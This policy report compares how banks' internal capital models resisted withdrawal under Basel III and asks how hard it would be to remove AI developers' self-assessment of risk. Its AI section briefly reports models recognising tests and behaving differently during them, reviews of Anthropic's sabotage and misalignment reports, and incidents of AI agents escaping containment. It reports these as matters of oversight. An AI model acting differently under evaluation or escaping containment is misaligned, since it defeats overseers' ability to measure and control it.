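The case for the cap is that regulators consider 4 enough for a bank that has no model, so requiring 6 from a bank that invested in one would discourage modelling. The agencies want to encourage modelling, and a statement from the FDIC says that the framework would give banks an incentive to pursue the models-based approach. But a model's result of 6 may reflect a risk that the standard formula misses, and detecting such risks is a large part of the reason for allowing models.

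The cap would also bias the result downwards, even if nobody manipulates anything, because it would let a bank use the lower of two results. Suppose the right figure is 4, and each method independently gives 3 half of the time and 5 the other half, so each is correct on average. The lower of the two results is 5 only when both are, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages 3.5. The higher of the two, which the Collins Amendment makes a bank use, averages 4.5.

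This would probably make little difference to the total at most banks. Without credit-risk models, a floor on the total would almost never bind. The imaginary bank would have RWA of 136 from lending and operational risk alone, well above the floor of 101.5. Even if market risk made up 90 of its standardised total of 140, its models would have to cut that 90 by 43 percent before the floor had any effect. FindKnowDo's *Industry Groups Ask Regulators to "Recalibrate" Basel III Rule Proposal* reports a study, done with the eight largest American banks, in which market-risk RWA rise by 89 percent under the standardised approach and by 30 percent under a mix of models and the standardised approach. The mixed figure is therefore about 31 percent lower. The study comes from trade associations that want lower requirements, but on these averages neither the missing floor nor the cap would bind. They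 would matter at individual banks with unusual trading positions.

Arnal and Lannoo conclude that the proposal is no precedent for weakening the floor in Europe, since the United States is not keeping its credit models while removing the check on them. They are right about lending, but in trading the agencies would keep the models and reject the check. Barr feared that other countries would follow, and Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) also raises that possibility.

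### What happens to total capital

A Federal Reserve staff memo (2026) separates the effect of the new risk weights and models from the effect of a second proposal, which would reduce the G-SIB surcharge, the extra capital that the most systemically important banks must hold. The stress-test figure below comes from the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026).

| Change | Effect on the largest banks' common equity requirement |
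| --- | --- |
| Basel III proposal, including the end of credit and operational risk models | +1.4% |
| Lower G-SIB surcharge | −3.8% |
| The two together | −2.4% |
| With proposed changes to stress tests as well | −4.8% |

These are percentages of the requirement, so a bank that had to hold $100 billion would have to hold $95.2 billion. Including the recent loosening of the leverage ratio, Barr put the fall in Tier 1 requirements at the most systemically important banks at 6 percent, or $60 billion. Federal Reserve staff put the figure at about $117 billion for the whole banking system.

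Barr counted more than 20 material departures from Basel that would lower capital requirements. A staff member told the board that the proposal was still stricter overall than the Basel standard. Both could be correct, because ending the use of credit-risk models would raise requirements and affect a much larger part of a bank's business. Staff also said that requirements would stay at least as strict as before the pandemic, and that the chance of bank failures would rise by an immaterial amount.

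Bowman told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected the Federal Reserve to vote on the final rules by the end of the year, according to Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*. Even a final vote may not settle when the models will be withdrawn, because the proposal set no deadline for putting the rules into practice, as Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in May in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*.

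### Other countries, and how one delay led to the next

Outside the United States, the question has been when to limit the models rather than whether to abolish them:

| | Start of the final Basel III rules | Output floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | 2023 | Stopped at 67.5% in February 2025 |
| Japan | March 2024 | 72.5% in March 2029 |
| Switzerland | January 2025 | 72.5% in 2028 |
| EU | January 2025, except trading-book rules | 72.5% in 2030 |
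| UK | January 2027, with trading-book models in January 2028 | 72.5% in 2030 |
| United States | No date | None proposed |

Canada introduced the floor first and then stopped raising it. Its supervisor, OSFI, set the floor at 65 percent in 2023 and planned to reach 72.5 percent in 2026. In 2024 it postponed the next increase by a year, and in February 2025 it suspended increases until further notice, citing other countries' slow progress. It promised banks at least two years' warning before resuming them. Japan and Switzerland kept to their timetables, so Canada could have continued without waiting for the United States.

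The delays built on each other most clearly in the rules for the trading book, the assets a bank holds to trade. Banks call these rules the FRTB, after the Basel Committee's "fundamental review of the trading book". The Committee first planned them for 2019, then for 2022, and moved them to 2023 because of the pandemic. The EU chose January 2025. Banks can move trading between Paris, London and New York far more easily than a mortgage business, so each government worried about applying the rules before the others did.

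CRR3 let the European Commission postpone the trading-book requirements by up to two years without new legislation. In 2024, when the American proposal had stalled, the Commission used the first year and moved the date to January 2026. In January 2025 the UK delayed its whole Basel package until 2027, citing uncertainty about the United States. That June the Commission, which could now cite delays in both the UK and the United States, used its second year and moved the date to January 2027. A month later the UK proposed delaying the rules for trading-book models until 2028, while keeping 2027 for the standardised method.

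By then the Commission had used up its power to postpone the rules. In April 2026 it published a draft of temporary changes that would reduce their capital effect from 2027, continuing the delay in a different form. The delay had begun because nobody knew what the United States would do. The United States had now published a proposal, and the main problem was that it was lenient.

Because of the postponement, EU banks still use the old methods to set their market-risk requirements during 2026, but need the new standardised method for the output floor, as Arnal and Lannoo explain. Banks therefore already do much of the work the new rules require.

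Arnal and Lannoo support the April draft because it is narrow and temporary, and they want the relief to depend on what the United States and the UK do. That is sensible for one country acting alone, but if every country makes its rules depend on the others, none has a date by which it must act. The United States has also cited other countries' behaviour. When Bowman asked whether it could adopt the Basel standards and depart from them at the same time, a Federal Reserve official replied that other jurisdictions also make targeted adjustments. The United States has no deadline, and Bautzer and Wilkes report that risk teams will struggle to get resources for the work without one. Banks that have not started will have a fair argument for more time when a date is set.

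### What made withdrawal possible

American regulators twice proposed the same ban on credit-risk models. The first package, which would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by 19 percent, failed. The second, which would lower them by 4.8 percent, had passed every vote it faced by December 2026. Banks' willingness to give up the models in exchange for a lower total requirement probably explains much of the difference, but the second package also came under a different president and spared most mid-sized banks.

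Whether the lower requirements compensated banks for losing the models depends on which changes one counts. Federal Reserve staff denied working towards a target for total capital, but said that higher charges for operational and market risk would roughly offset the proposed reductions in the stress tests. The 2017 deal similarly removed banks' operational risk models, with a promise that total requirements would not rise. The cut in the G-SIB surcharge is harder to explain as compensation, because it is almost three times as large as the whole increase from the Basel III proposal and has nothing to do with models.

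The Collins Amendment probably mattered more than any payment, because it had already stopped credit models from saving banks capital. If a government moved the imaginary bank to an approach that kept Basel's standardised weights and trading models but allowed no credit or operational risk models, the bank's RWA would be 138. That is about 10 percent above the 126 under the Collins Amendment, and the whole increase would come from the new charge for operational risk. It is 36 percent above the 101.5 under the EU's full output floor, mostly because the bank would lose its credit models.

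## Why was the permission so hard to take back?

European banks kept their credit models but lost their operational risk models, and banks in the United States are close to losing both. An explanation of why the permission was hard to withdraw also has to account for the cases where regulators withdrew more of it.

### A few banks with much to lose

The floor imposes large costs on a few firms and spreads a small benefit over everyone else. Deutsche Bank expects the full floor to add €118 billion to its risk-weighted assets, which would require about €9.4 billion of capital at the 8 percent minimum. A taxpayer becomes slightly less likely to have to help pay for a bank rescue. Only the bank has enough at stake to justify paying staff to track the rule for ten years.

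The records of who contacts the rule-makers look much as this explanation predicts:

| | Financial industry | Public-interest groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responses to 52 Basel Committee and European Commission consultations, 2008 to 2020 | 2,031 | 14 |
| Meetings with the Commission on Basel III, late 2019 to early 2023 | 176 | 2 |
| Meetings with the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the banking bill | about 200 | 4 |

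The consultation figures come from Commain's doctoral thesis, *When Does Finance Win?* (2022), which covers 2,788 responses and counts a joint letter once for each signatory. Public bodies and companies outside finance sent most of the rest. The 2014 proposal for a floor drew 52 responses, and the 2016 proposal to limit the models drew 83.

The meeting figures come from Social Europe's *How the banking lobby diluted EU regulation* (2023), by Michael Peters of Finanzwende, a German group that campaigns for stricter financial rules. He took them from the EU's lobby register and from disclosures that officials and members of parliament have to make. Civil society had about 1 percent of the Commission's meetings on Basel III, while Euronews (2025) found that non-governmental organisations had 16 percent of the Commission's meetings on all subjects.

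Some of this contact is ordinary supervision. The EBA's *Public Meeting Register April 2025* (2025) lists a meeting between the agency's chair and Commerzbank about market developments, simpler rules and Basel III. The bank sent its chief risk officer and two heads of public affairs, so the people who could inform the EBA about risk were also there to influence it.

Commain also compared the first proposals with the final rules on 29 issues, because counting meetings does not measure influence. The rules became softer on 17 issues, stayed about as strict on ten and became stricter on two. One of those two was the calculation of total risk-weighted assets, because of the output floor. Banks did much better on the standardised approach for credit risk, where every cut in risk weights also lowers the output floor. For loans to other banks, for example, the Committee first proposed weights of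 30 to 300 percent and settled on 20 to 150 percent.

Lobbying therefore seems to explain the details of the floor better than its survival. Commain found that banks succeeded when they organised well, but only in circumstances they did not control. Across the 29 issues, complicated rules seemed to help banks, while public attention and promises by political leaders seemed to work against them. Outsiders can follow a headline figure such as 72.5 percent more easily than a table of risk weights.

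### Governments protecting their own banks

Governments might have defended the models even if banks had not lobbied them. Where companies get most of their financing from banks, ministers have reason to fear any rule that could reduce lending. Political scientists call this influence structural power. Mitchell (2021), in *The Power of Delay*, tested the idea with data on when the Basel Committee's members put parts of Basel III into force between 2011 and 2019. Countries that relied on banks rather than capital markets adopted the parts that suited their banks sooner and the unfavourable parts later.

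Better evidence on the negotiations comes from Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022), in *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*. They collected the positions that regulators from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Japan and the EU took on 30 proposals for Basel II and Basel III. They then compared each position with that of the country's largest bank, its "national champion":

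| Position of the national champion | Regulator opposed the proposal | Regulator did not oppose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opposed, more strongly than foreign champions | 28 | 8 |
| Opposed, no more strongly than foreign champions | 8 | 75 |
| Not opposed | 0 | 53 |

Regulators never opposed a proposal that their national champion bank accepted. But they went along with most proposals the bank disliked, as long as its foreign rivals disliked them just as much. They usually objected when a rule threatened to put their own bank at a disadvantage against those rivals.

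The Committee keeps its discussions secret, so the evidence for these positions comes mainly from leaks to the trade magazine Risk.net, with speeches and parliamentary papers filling gaps. When Haselmann and colleagues found no statement from a regulator, they counted it as not opposed, so they probably missed some objections.

This explanation fits the American position unusually well. The researchers found that American and British regulators resisted rules that hurt investment banks, such as trading rules, while Europeans blocked rules that raised capital for lending. The 2026 American proposal fits this pattern. It would end the use of models in lending, where US banks gained little from them, and keep them in trading without a floor.

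It works less well for the banking system as a whole. Smaller German and French banks supported stricter rules for internal models because they thought the models gave large competitors an unfair advantage. Their regulators sided with the large banks anyway. Once Haselmann and colleagues accounted for the champion's view, they found that small banks' views had no clear effect, even in countries where small banks had a large share of the market.

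Structural power also doesn't predict which countries have been slow to adopt the floor. Japan defended the models in 2016 but has kept to its timetable, and Finland's supervisor resists relief that would help Nordea. The United States relies more on capital markets than Europe does, yet it has no date for the final rules.

### Supervisors who believed in the models

Some officials thought the floor was bad policy, and Felix Hufeld of BaFin still thought so after the negotiation. A supervisor who has examined and approved a model also has a reputation at stake, because a rule overriding the model implies that the approval was not worth much.

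The split among European authorities partly supports the idea that supervisors are reluctant to criticise models they approved. The ECB inherited most of its banks' models from national supervisors, so it could criticise the models without criticising its own decisions, and it has defended the floor. BaFin and France's ACPR had approved models themselves and resisted the floor in 2016. But the Dutch and Finnish supervisors also worked with models for years, and they now oppose weakening the floor.

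Belief is a less convincing explanation when an official changes position. Haselmann and colleagues quote two speeches by Andreas Dombret of the Bundesbank. In October 2015 he called output floors "a reasonable approach" because they kept the complexity of risk-based rules in check. In November 2016 he listed preventing a floor as one of Germany's two main aims.

The researchers present this as a regulator coming round to his national champion's view. More charitably, Dombret may have liked the idea until he saw the range published in March 2016, which went up to 90 percent, but that would explain a demand for a lower floor, and he asked for no floor at all. By October 2015 he had probably known for months that banks disliked the proposal, since they had been able to comment on it from December 2014. The new information in 2016 was mostly about how much the floor would cost, which suggests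 that cost changed his position more than new evidence about models did.

### Past spending and present savings

According to *From failure to failure* (Lall, 2012), the permission became hard to withdraw before it took effect. In 1997 the IIF, the large banks' global association, began pressing for the use of banks' own ratings. Economists at the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve doubted that the ratings were good enough, and the Basel Committee's first paper on Basel II, in 1999, had only a few paragraphs on the idea. By mid-2000 every Committee member had accepted it. The second draft, in 2001, set it out in detail, and the IIF listed it among seven areas where the Committee had already adopted the IIF's recommendations.

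Smaller banks and several developing countries objected at that point, but regulators wanted to finish and large banks had already spent heavily on new systems. Lall argues that the IIF arrived first because it knew the Committee's plans early, partly through personal ties. A former Committee chair had helped found the IIF.

Banks then built their lending around the lower requirements. In the earlier example of a €200,000 mortgage, the floor costs the bank about €157 a year. The bank can charge a new borrower for that, but not one whose interest rate it has already fixed for 20 years.

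The American case suggests that banks defended their models more because the models still saved them money than because they had already spent money on them. Large American banks had paid for credit models too, but the Collins Amendment kept those models from lowering their capital requirements, and the agencies' ban on them survived the fight over the 2023 proposal. In Europe, the models still saved capital, and banks fought for them. If past spending were the main obstacle, the two groups should have resisted about equally.

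Operational risk fits the same pattern. It makes up 13 percent of large banks' minimum capital, against 79 percent for credit risk, according to Basel Committee figures that Commain reproduces, so European banks had less to lose there. Trading models fit the pattern less well. Market risk makes up under 4 percent of the minimum on average, yet the rules on it have faced some of the longest delays. The average probably understates what is at stake for American and British banks with large trading books.

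### Rules that favour whatever is already in place

The Basel Committee decides by consensus, and Haselmann and colleagues report that it has never taken a vote. Once Basel II had allowed the models, restricting them required every country's agreement, so any country that wanted to keep them could block the change.

By the researchers' count, the Committee delayed, weakened or dropped 11 of the 30 proposals. Their results imply that these included all eight proposals that affected some countries' champions more than others, but only three of the other 22. The count is less reliable for the floor itself, which they list as dropped although the Committee agreed it in 2017. Commain lists it as stricter than first proposed, because the early plans for Basel III had only the old floor tied to Basel I. The two studies disagree about whether banks won because they begin and end at different points.

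Germany preferred no floor, so the need for consensus alone would have produced none. But the floor was part of a package, and BaFin had wanted other parts of it, including a standardised approach that distinguished better between risks. Rejecting the floor would have jeopardised those parts too.

The agreement then had to pass through lawmaking in each country. Lall expected this to matter little for Basel II, because legislators rarely understand capital rules well enough to challenge them. He thought a serious review by well-informed legislators would remove the advantage of the firms that arrived first. In the EU, lawmaking gave those firms another opportunity to influence the rules. Agence Europe's *Commission submits reform faithful to Basel III agreement* reported the Commission's 2021 estimate that the final rules would raise capital requirements by 18.5 percent with no allowance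 for European conditions, and by 8 to 9 percent in 2030 under its own proposal. The proposal therefore removed more than half of the increase before Parliament and the member states began to negotiate.

Repeated decisions favour a side that can keep lobbying. Suppose a rule has to survive five of them, such as the Basel agreement, the Commission's proposal, the votes of ministers and Parliament, and a later review. If it has an 80% chance of getting through each one unchanged, it has only about a one in three chance of getting through all five. Lobbying again costs a bank association little. In a 2026 entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, the French Banking Federation asks for an earlier review of the relief from the floor, so French banks were lobbying in Berlin as well as in Paris and Brussels.

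Later stages of rulemaking do not always weaken a rule. Commain found that EU law was as strict as the Basel text on 12 of the 20 issues it had covered by then, and softer on the other eight. This finding partly corrects earlier work by political scientists such as Howarth and Quaglia, who emphasised the EU's efforts to weaken the first Basel III rules. EU legislators also rejected the parallel stack that banks had wanted.

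The need for consensus in Basel cannot explain why European legislators kept the models, because any country may withdraw them on its own. Inertia protected the models in Europe, but it helped make them worthless in the United States, where banks would have needed a new law to remove the Collins Amendment.

### Figures that come from the banks

To estimate what a new rule will cost, officials have to work out how it would change each bank's risk-weighted assets, using data from the banks' own records. In November 2016 the European Banking Federation's board called for a quantitative impact assessment before any final decision (*EBF asks Basel Committee to respect G20 mandate*). The request was reasonable, but an assessment takes time and depends on the banks' cooperation. It also usually describes costs more precisely than benefits, because a bank can report its extra capital to the nearest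 million while nobody can be that precise about a crisis the capital might prevent.

This helps explain why the early debate focused on large cost estimates, but not why the pressure continued after the estimates fell. The EBA's projected capital shortfall for 2030 is now under half a billion euros, yet the Commission is reconsidering the floor.

Authorities can also use supervisory data to answer the banks. The Paypers' *ECB debates the publishing of a report for EU banks capital requirements* reported that, after Donald Trump's election in 2024, several senior ECB officials wanted to counter bank lobbying by publishing an internal comparison of European and American requirements. In the American dispute of 2023, the banks complained about unpublished data, and the regulators' proposal failed even though the regulators had better access to figures.

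### Capture or honest disagreement?

Regulatory capture means that officials serve the firms they regulate at the public's expense. Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, observed that scholars often use capture to explain weak rules without a good understanding of how it works. Commain's useful test requires that the rule changed, that the lobby wanted the change, and that the lobbying caused it.

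In September 2022 the BdB, which represents Germany's private banks, and French banks wrote to Germany's finance minister, Christian Lindner. They asked for permanent relief for mortgages and for loans to companies without credit ratings, and for a floor that applied only to whole banking groups (BdB 2022). The final law gave temporary relief for both kinds of loan and mostly refused the group-level floor. But the European Commission had proposed a group-level floor a year before the letter, so when a legal text matches a request, it may be only because banks and officials already agreed.

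Haselmann and colleagues examined whether regulators' careers contributed to capture. They used software to assess whether about 1,400 speeches by regulators were favourable to regulation, and compared the results with the national champion's view of the proposals then under discussion. On the proposals that divided the champions, the link between a speech's tone and the champion's view was more than twice as strong for regulators who had worked at a large bank for over five years. The tone of their remarks on other economic subjects did not follow the champion's view, so a general change of mood is an unlikely explanation.

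However, the effect was only a few percentage points, and former bankers may sincerely share the views of their old profession. The researchers think influence by large banks is the most likely explanation but concede that they cannot clearly separate it from the others. Any such influence also had limits, since their table shows that regulators did not oppose 83 of the 119 proposals that their largest bank disliked. The evidence is more consistent with regulators protecting that bank from foreign competition than with regulators doing whatever it asks.

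An official who sincerely believes that capital should follow risk should hold that view no matter who benefits. They should want higher weights for risky government bonds, even if banks in their own country hold many of them. The Committee discussed such weights and then left them out. They should also object when a rule lets a bank ignore a model's result because it is too high, as the American proposal for trading would. Comparing what each authority said on these questions with its position on the floor would be a fairer test of sincerity than asking whether it agreed with its banks once.

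Behn and colleagues used similar logic to test the banks' estimates. Applying it fully to regulators would require the Basel Committee's dated internal papers. If an authority objected before it knew the cost to its own banks, or changed its objections when the evidence about models changed, honest disagreement would be the better explanation. That explanation would be much harder to believe if the authority objected only after seeing the figures for its national champion.

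## How hard would it be to withdraw self-assessment from AI developers?

Banks defended their internal models hardest where the models reduced the capital they had to hold. Most AI developers have no comparable requirement that self-assessment could reduce, and no official approval that a regulator could withdraw. They assess the danger of their own systems largely because few laws give that job to anyone else.

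In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, and cited the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent. This report goes further by comparing developers' own assessments with banks' risk models, and what it says about that comparison is inference from the banking case. The fit is loose, partly because an AI developer often chooses how to measure risk as well as doing the measuring, whereas the Basel Committee writes the formula for banks.

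### What developers judge for themselves

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to formally permitting self-assessment. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, such as sorting job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. (The preamble excludes systems that calculate banks' capital requirements.) For most of these uses, the supplier checks the system against the Act's requirements and signs a declaration of compliance before putting it on the market. The Act requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, only for some biometric systems and for products such as medical devices where safety law already requires one.

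Article 43 of the Act also lets the European Commission replace self-assessment with outside assessment for the other high-risk uses. It can do this by a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months, whereas taking credit models away from EU banks would need a full new law. Before using this power, the Commission must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies. It will have little evidence for some time, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for the uses listed above and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

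Separate rules cover the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. Their developers must evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with weapons or loss of human control. Most do so by following a code of practice from July 2025, under which each company defines its own risk tiers and decides which risks are acceptable. Under the code, companies should also use independent evaluators, unless they have searched for qualified ones and found none. If necessary, the Commission can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

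California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer sets the thresholds for catastrophic risk and judges whether a model has crossed them, so its own assessment determines which of its promised safeguards the law will enforce. The developer must describe how it uses outside assessors but need not use any. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027, with an oversight office inside the state department that supervises banks.

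A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers let the government examine their most capable models before release. The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing. According to an analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, the president could not have imposed licensing alone, because that would require an existing statutory power or a new law from Congress. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order set out the basis for a workable system but left it optional. As *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out, the administration has not published the framework, so outsiders do not know which models it covers.

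In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it, too, is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

| Rule | What the developer decides | What would move the decision elsewhere |
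| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses | Whether its system complies | A delegated act by the Commission |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | How large the risks are and which are acceptable | Case by case, the Commission's existing powers; for every model, probably a new law |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Where the thresholds lie and whether a model crosses them | A new state law |
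| US federal framework | Formally, whether to take part | An act of Congress, or an existing power that covers the case |

### How good are the self-assessments?

The best-documented case is Anthropic's, because the company publishes long reports on the risks of its models and lets outsiders check parts of them. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered, among other risks, the danger that AI would speed up AI research faster than anyone could manage the results. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's threshold for this risk is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

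In its August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet ...". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that the company added that the overall figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

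METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

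Comparing a figure of 1.97 with a threshold of 2 is similar to applying the 0.5 percent cut-off in the EU's relief for companies without credit ratings, but the AI measurement is much less precise. Brinsa reports that METR's benchmark-based estimates of the acceleration ran from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the assumed difficulty of the test questions. With a range that wide, whoever chooses the central estimate largely decides whether it reaches the threshold.

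This does not show that Anthropic skewed the number in its own favour. The company gave METR the private version and thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the public first saw only the more reassuring part of an uncertain judgement, and learned about the rest almost three months later.

METR's other reviews of Anthropic are mixed. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the evidence in the company's report on sabotage by its models "generally clearly represented". In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to publish a revised version.

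Some faults were simple oversights rather than judgement calls. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen how people use a model, and it revised its earlier rating for some chemical and biological risks (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The European Central Bank's inspectors found simple oversights in bank models too.

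Developers also rewrite the commitments they assess themselves against. Anthropic's August report lists changes since the previous report to its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and to its rules on redaction and review. In February 2026 the company had dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Some changes may be improvements, since it is easy to set a threshold badly before anyone has seen the capability it describes. But a bank cannot change the 0.5 percent in EU law when it finds the figure inconvenient. California requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons, but does not prevent the change.

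The evidence on AI developers' self-assessments is thinner than what researchers had on banks. Nearly all of it comes from one company, which discloses more than it has to, so it cannot show whether developers in general lean towards reassuring results. Nobody has found an AI equivalent of the German comparison between loans already under banks' models and loans still awaiting approval to move onto them. According to the legal research institute LawAI, its US policy director, Mackenzie Arnold, considers voluntary company reports insufficient after a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped containment. He wants mandatory incident reports and government powers to investigate.

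### Do banking's obstacles exist in AI?

**A few firms have much to lose.** This obstacle is greater in AI than it was in banking. A handful of developers would bear most of the cost of outside assessment, and each has enormous sums at stake. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and promotes a potential market of $30 trillion. Even a short delay hurts a developer when its rivals are close behind. But AI gets far more public attention than risk weights ever did, and public attention seemed to work against the banks.

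**Governments that protect their own firms.** Bank regulators mostly objected to rules that put their own large banks at a disadvantage. American officials want American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, so AI developers can argue, much as bank lobbyists did, that strict rules would put them at a disadvantage. If AI follows the same pattern, the EU, which has few frontier developers, should find it easier to be strict with them than with the many European companies that build or use high-risk systems. So far, the EU has kept its rules for the most capable models and postponed those for high-risk systems. This fits the pattern, but the technical standards for high-risk systems were also late, which would have justified a delay anyway.

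**Officials with approvals to defend** are mostly not an obstacle yet, because hardly any officials have signed off on a developer's assessment, but that could change quickly. In July 2026 the Trump administration cleared OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 broadly, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical analysis from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. An official who clears a model based on the company's own tests has a reason to defend those tests.

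AI differs most from banking in what developers already gain from self-assessment, because no general rule reduces their obligations by a measured amount when an assessment is reassuring. A developer does benefit from placing a model below its own threshold, since it can release the model sooner and with fewer restrictions, but that benefit comes from the company's own policy. A law that attached lighter duties to a low self-rating would make the benefit worth defending. Legislators who want to keep the option of outside assessment should be most careful about passing such a law.

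Past spending also looks less important. A developer would probably need its tests and safety staff even if someone else made the final decision. Companies replace AI models within months, so few would be in the position of a bank that has fixed the price of a 20-year mortgage on the assumption that its risk weight will stay low.

The Basel rules rest on an international agreement, but AI developers' freedom to assess themselves does not, so a single government could end it without waiting for consensus. In the United States, procedure still favours the existing arrangement, because self-assessment continues unless Congress legislates. The reverse is true for high-risk uses in the EU, where the Commission could withdraw self-assessment through a delegated act under Article 43, and opponents would need a majority to stop it. They could still lobby the Commission before it acted, as banks did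 successfully over the output floor.

Bank regulators and METR both depended on data from the firms they assessed, but bank inspectors could demand the records behind a model, and METR had no such authority at Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw internal metrics and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for getting the report at all.

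That concession may be fair for a voluntary review. But a review on those terms would be a poor basis for withdrawing self-assessment, because a government would have to justify its decision with evidence that the developer controls.

### No table to fall back on

The output floor relies on the standardised approach, and AI has no equivalent of that approach's table of risk weights. A regulator that rejected a developer's assessment would have to decide what to use instead, and all the candidates have problems.

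Standard tests are the obvious replacement for self-assessment, but Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, according to ai.rud.is. The models now score too well for the tests to measure further progress. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, a problem banks don't have with borrowers, who don't repay more reliably because a bank is checking its risk model. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

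Nobody can also check most results of AI risk assessments against later events. A "low" rating for catastrophic risk is consistent with many years without incident, but also with a disaster within months. Bank supervisors faced a milder version of this problem with loans to large companies, and sometimes imposed a fixed value in place of the bank's own estimate. The AI equivalent may be a fixed set of safeguards that applies when nobody can measure the risk well. These safeguards would be easier to write than a standard measure of danger.

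Qualified assessors are also scarce. Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its offices and internal tools in October 2026 but kept the right to require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Even the European Central Bank needed consultants to help it inspect bank models, and the US government had less expertise to begin with. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that nobody had hired the experts needed for the work and called the resulting approvals "almost vibes-based", in remarks that PYMNTS reproduced.

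The few existing assessors may be too close to the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among its requirements for evaluators, and excludes those who hold equity in the company they assess. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR still falls short. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also considers METR too small and objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

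The last objection matters most for this comparison. Bank supervisors sometimes grew close to the banks too, but no bank could end its own supervision. METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which suggests that it is willing to criticise its host. An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared without redactions by Anthropic, even though the company had the right to veto it. This reflects well on both organisations, but a regulator could not rely on the same goodwill from a developer that was about to lose something by showing it.

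The speed of AI development would make withdrawing self-assessment harder. METR's November review assessed the models that Anthropic had in mid-July, about 16 weeks earlier. Inspections of bank models took longer, but a bank would still be making the same kind of loan when the inspection ended. Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. If an AI rule were phased in as slowly as the output floor, by the time it took full effect it would apply to systems that the people who wrote it could not have described.

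### When the US government acted overnight

One episode seems to contradict this. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order that disclaimed licensing, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using the new model, but in practice it ended the public's access. No bank regulator has ever removed a large bank's credit models that fast. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

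However, the government removed two products for less than three weeks and did not change Anthropic's right to assess itself. In August, the company published its next risk report, using thresholds it had just revised.

The controls did change how another developer behaved. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and it waited until July for permission to launch more widely. The progressive Center for American Progress calls the outcome a licensing system in all but name, and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) reached much the same conclusion. If companies now need informal permission to release a model, their own assessments no longer determine whether they can release it, whatever the wording of the executive order.

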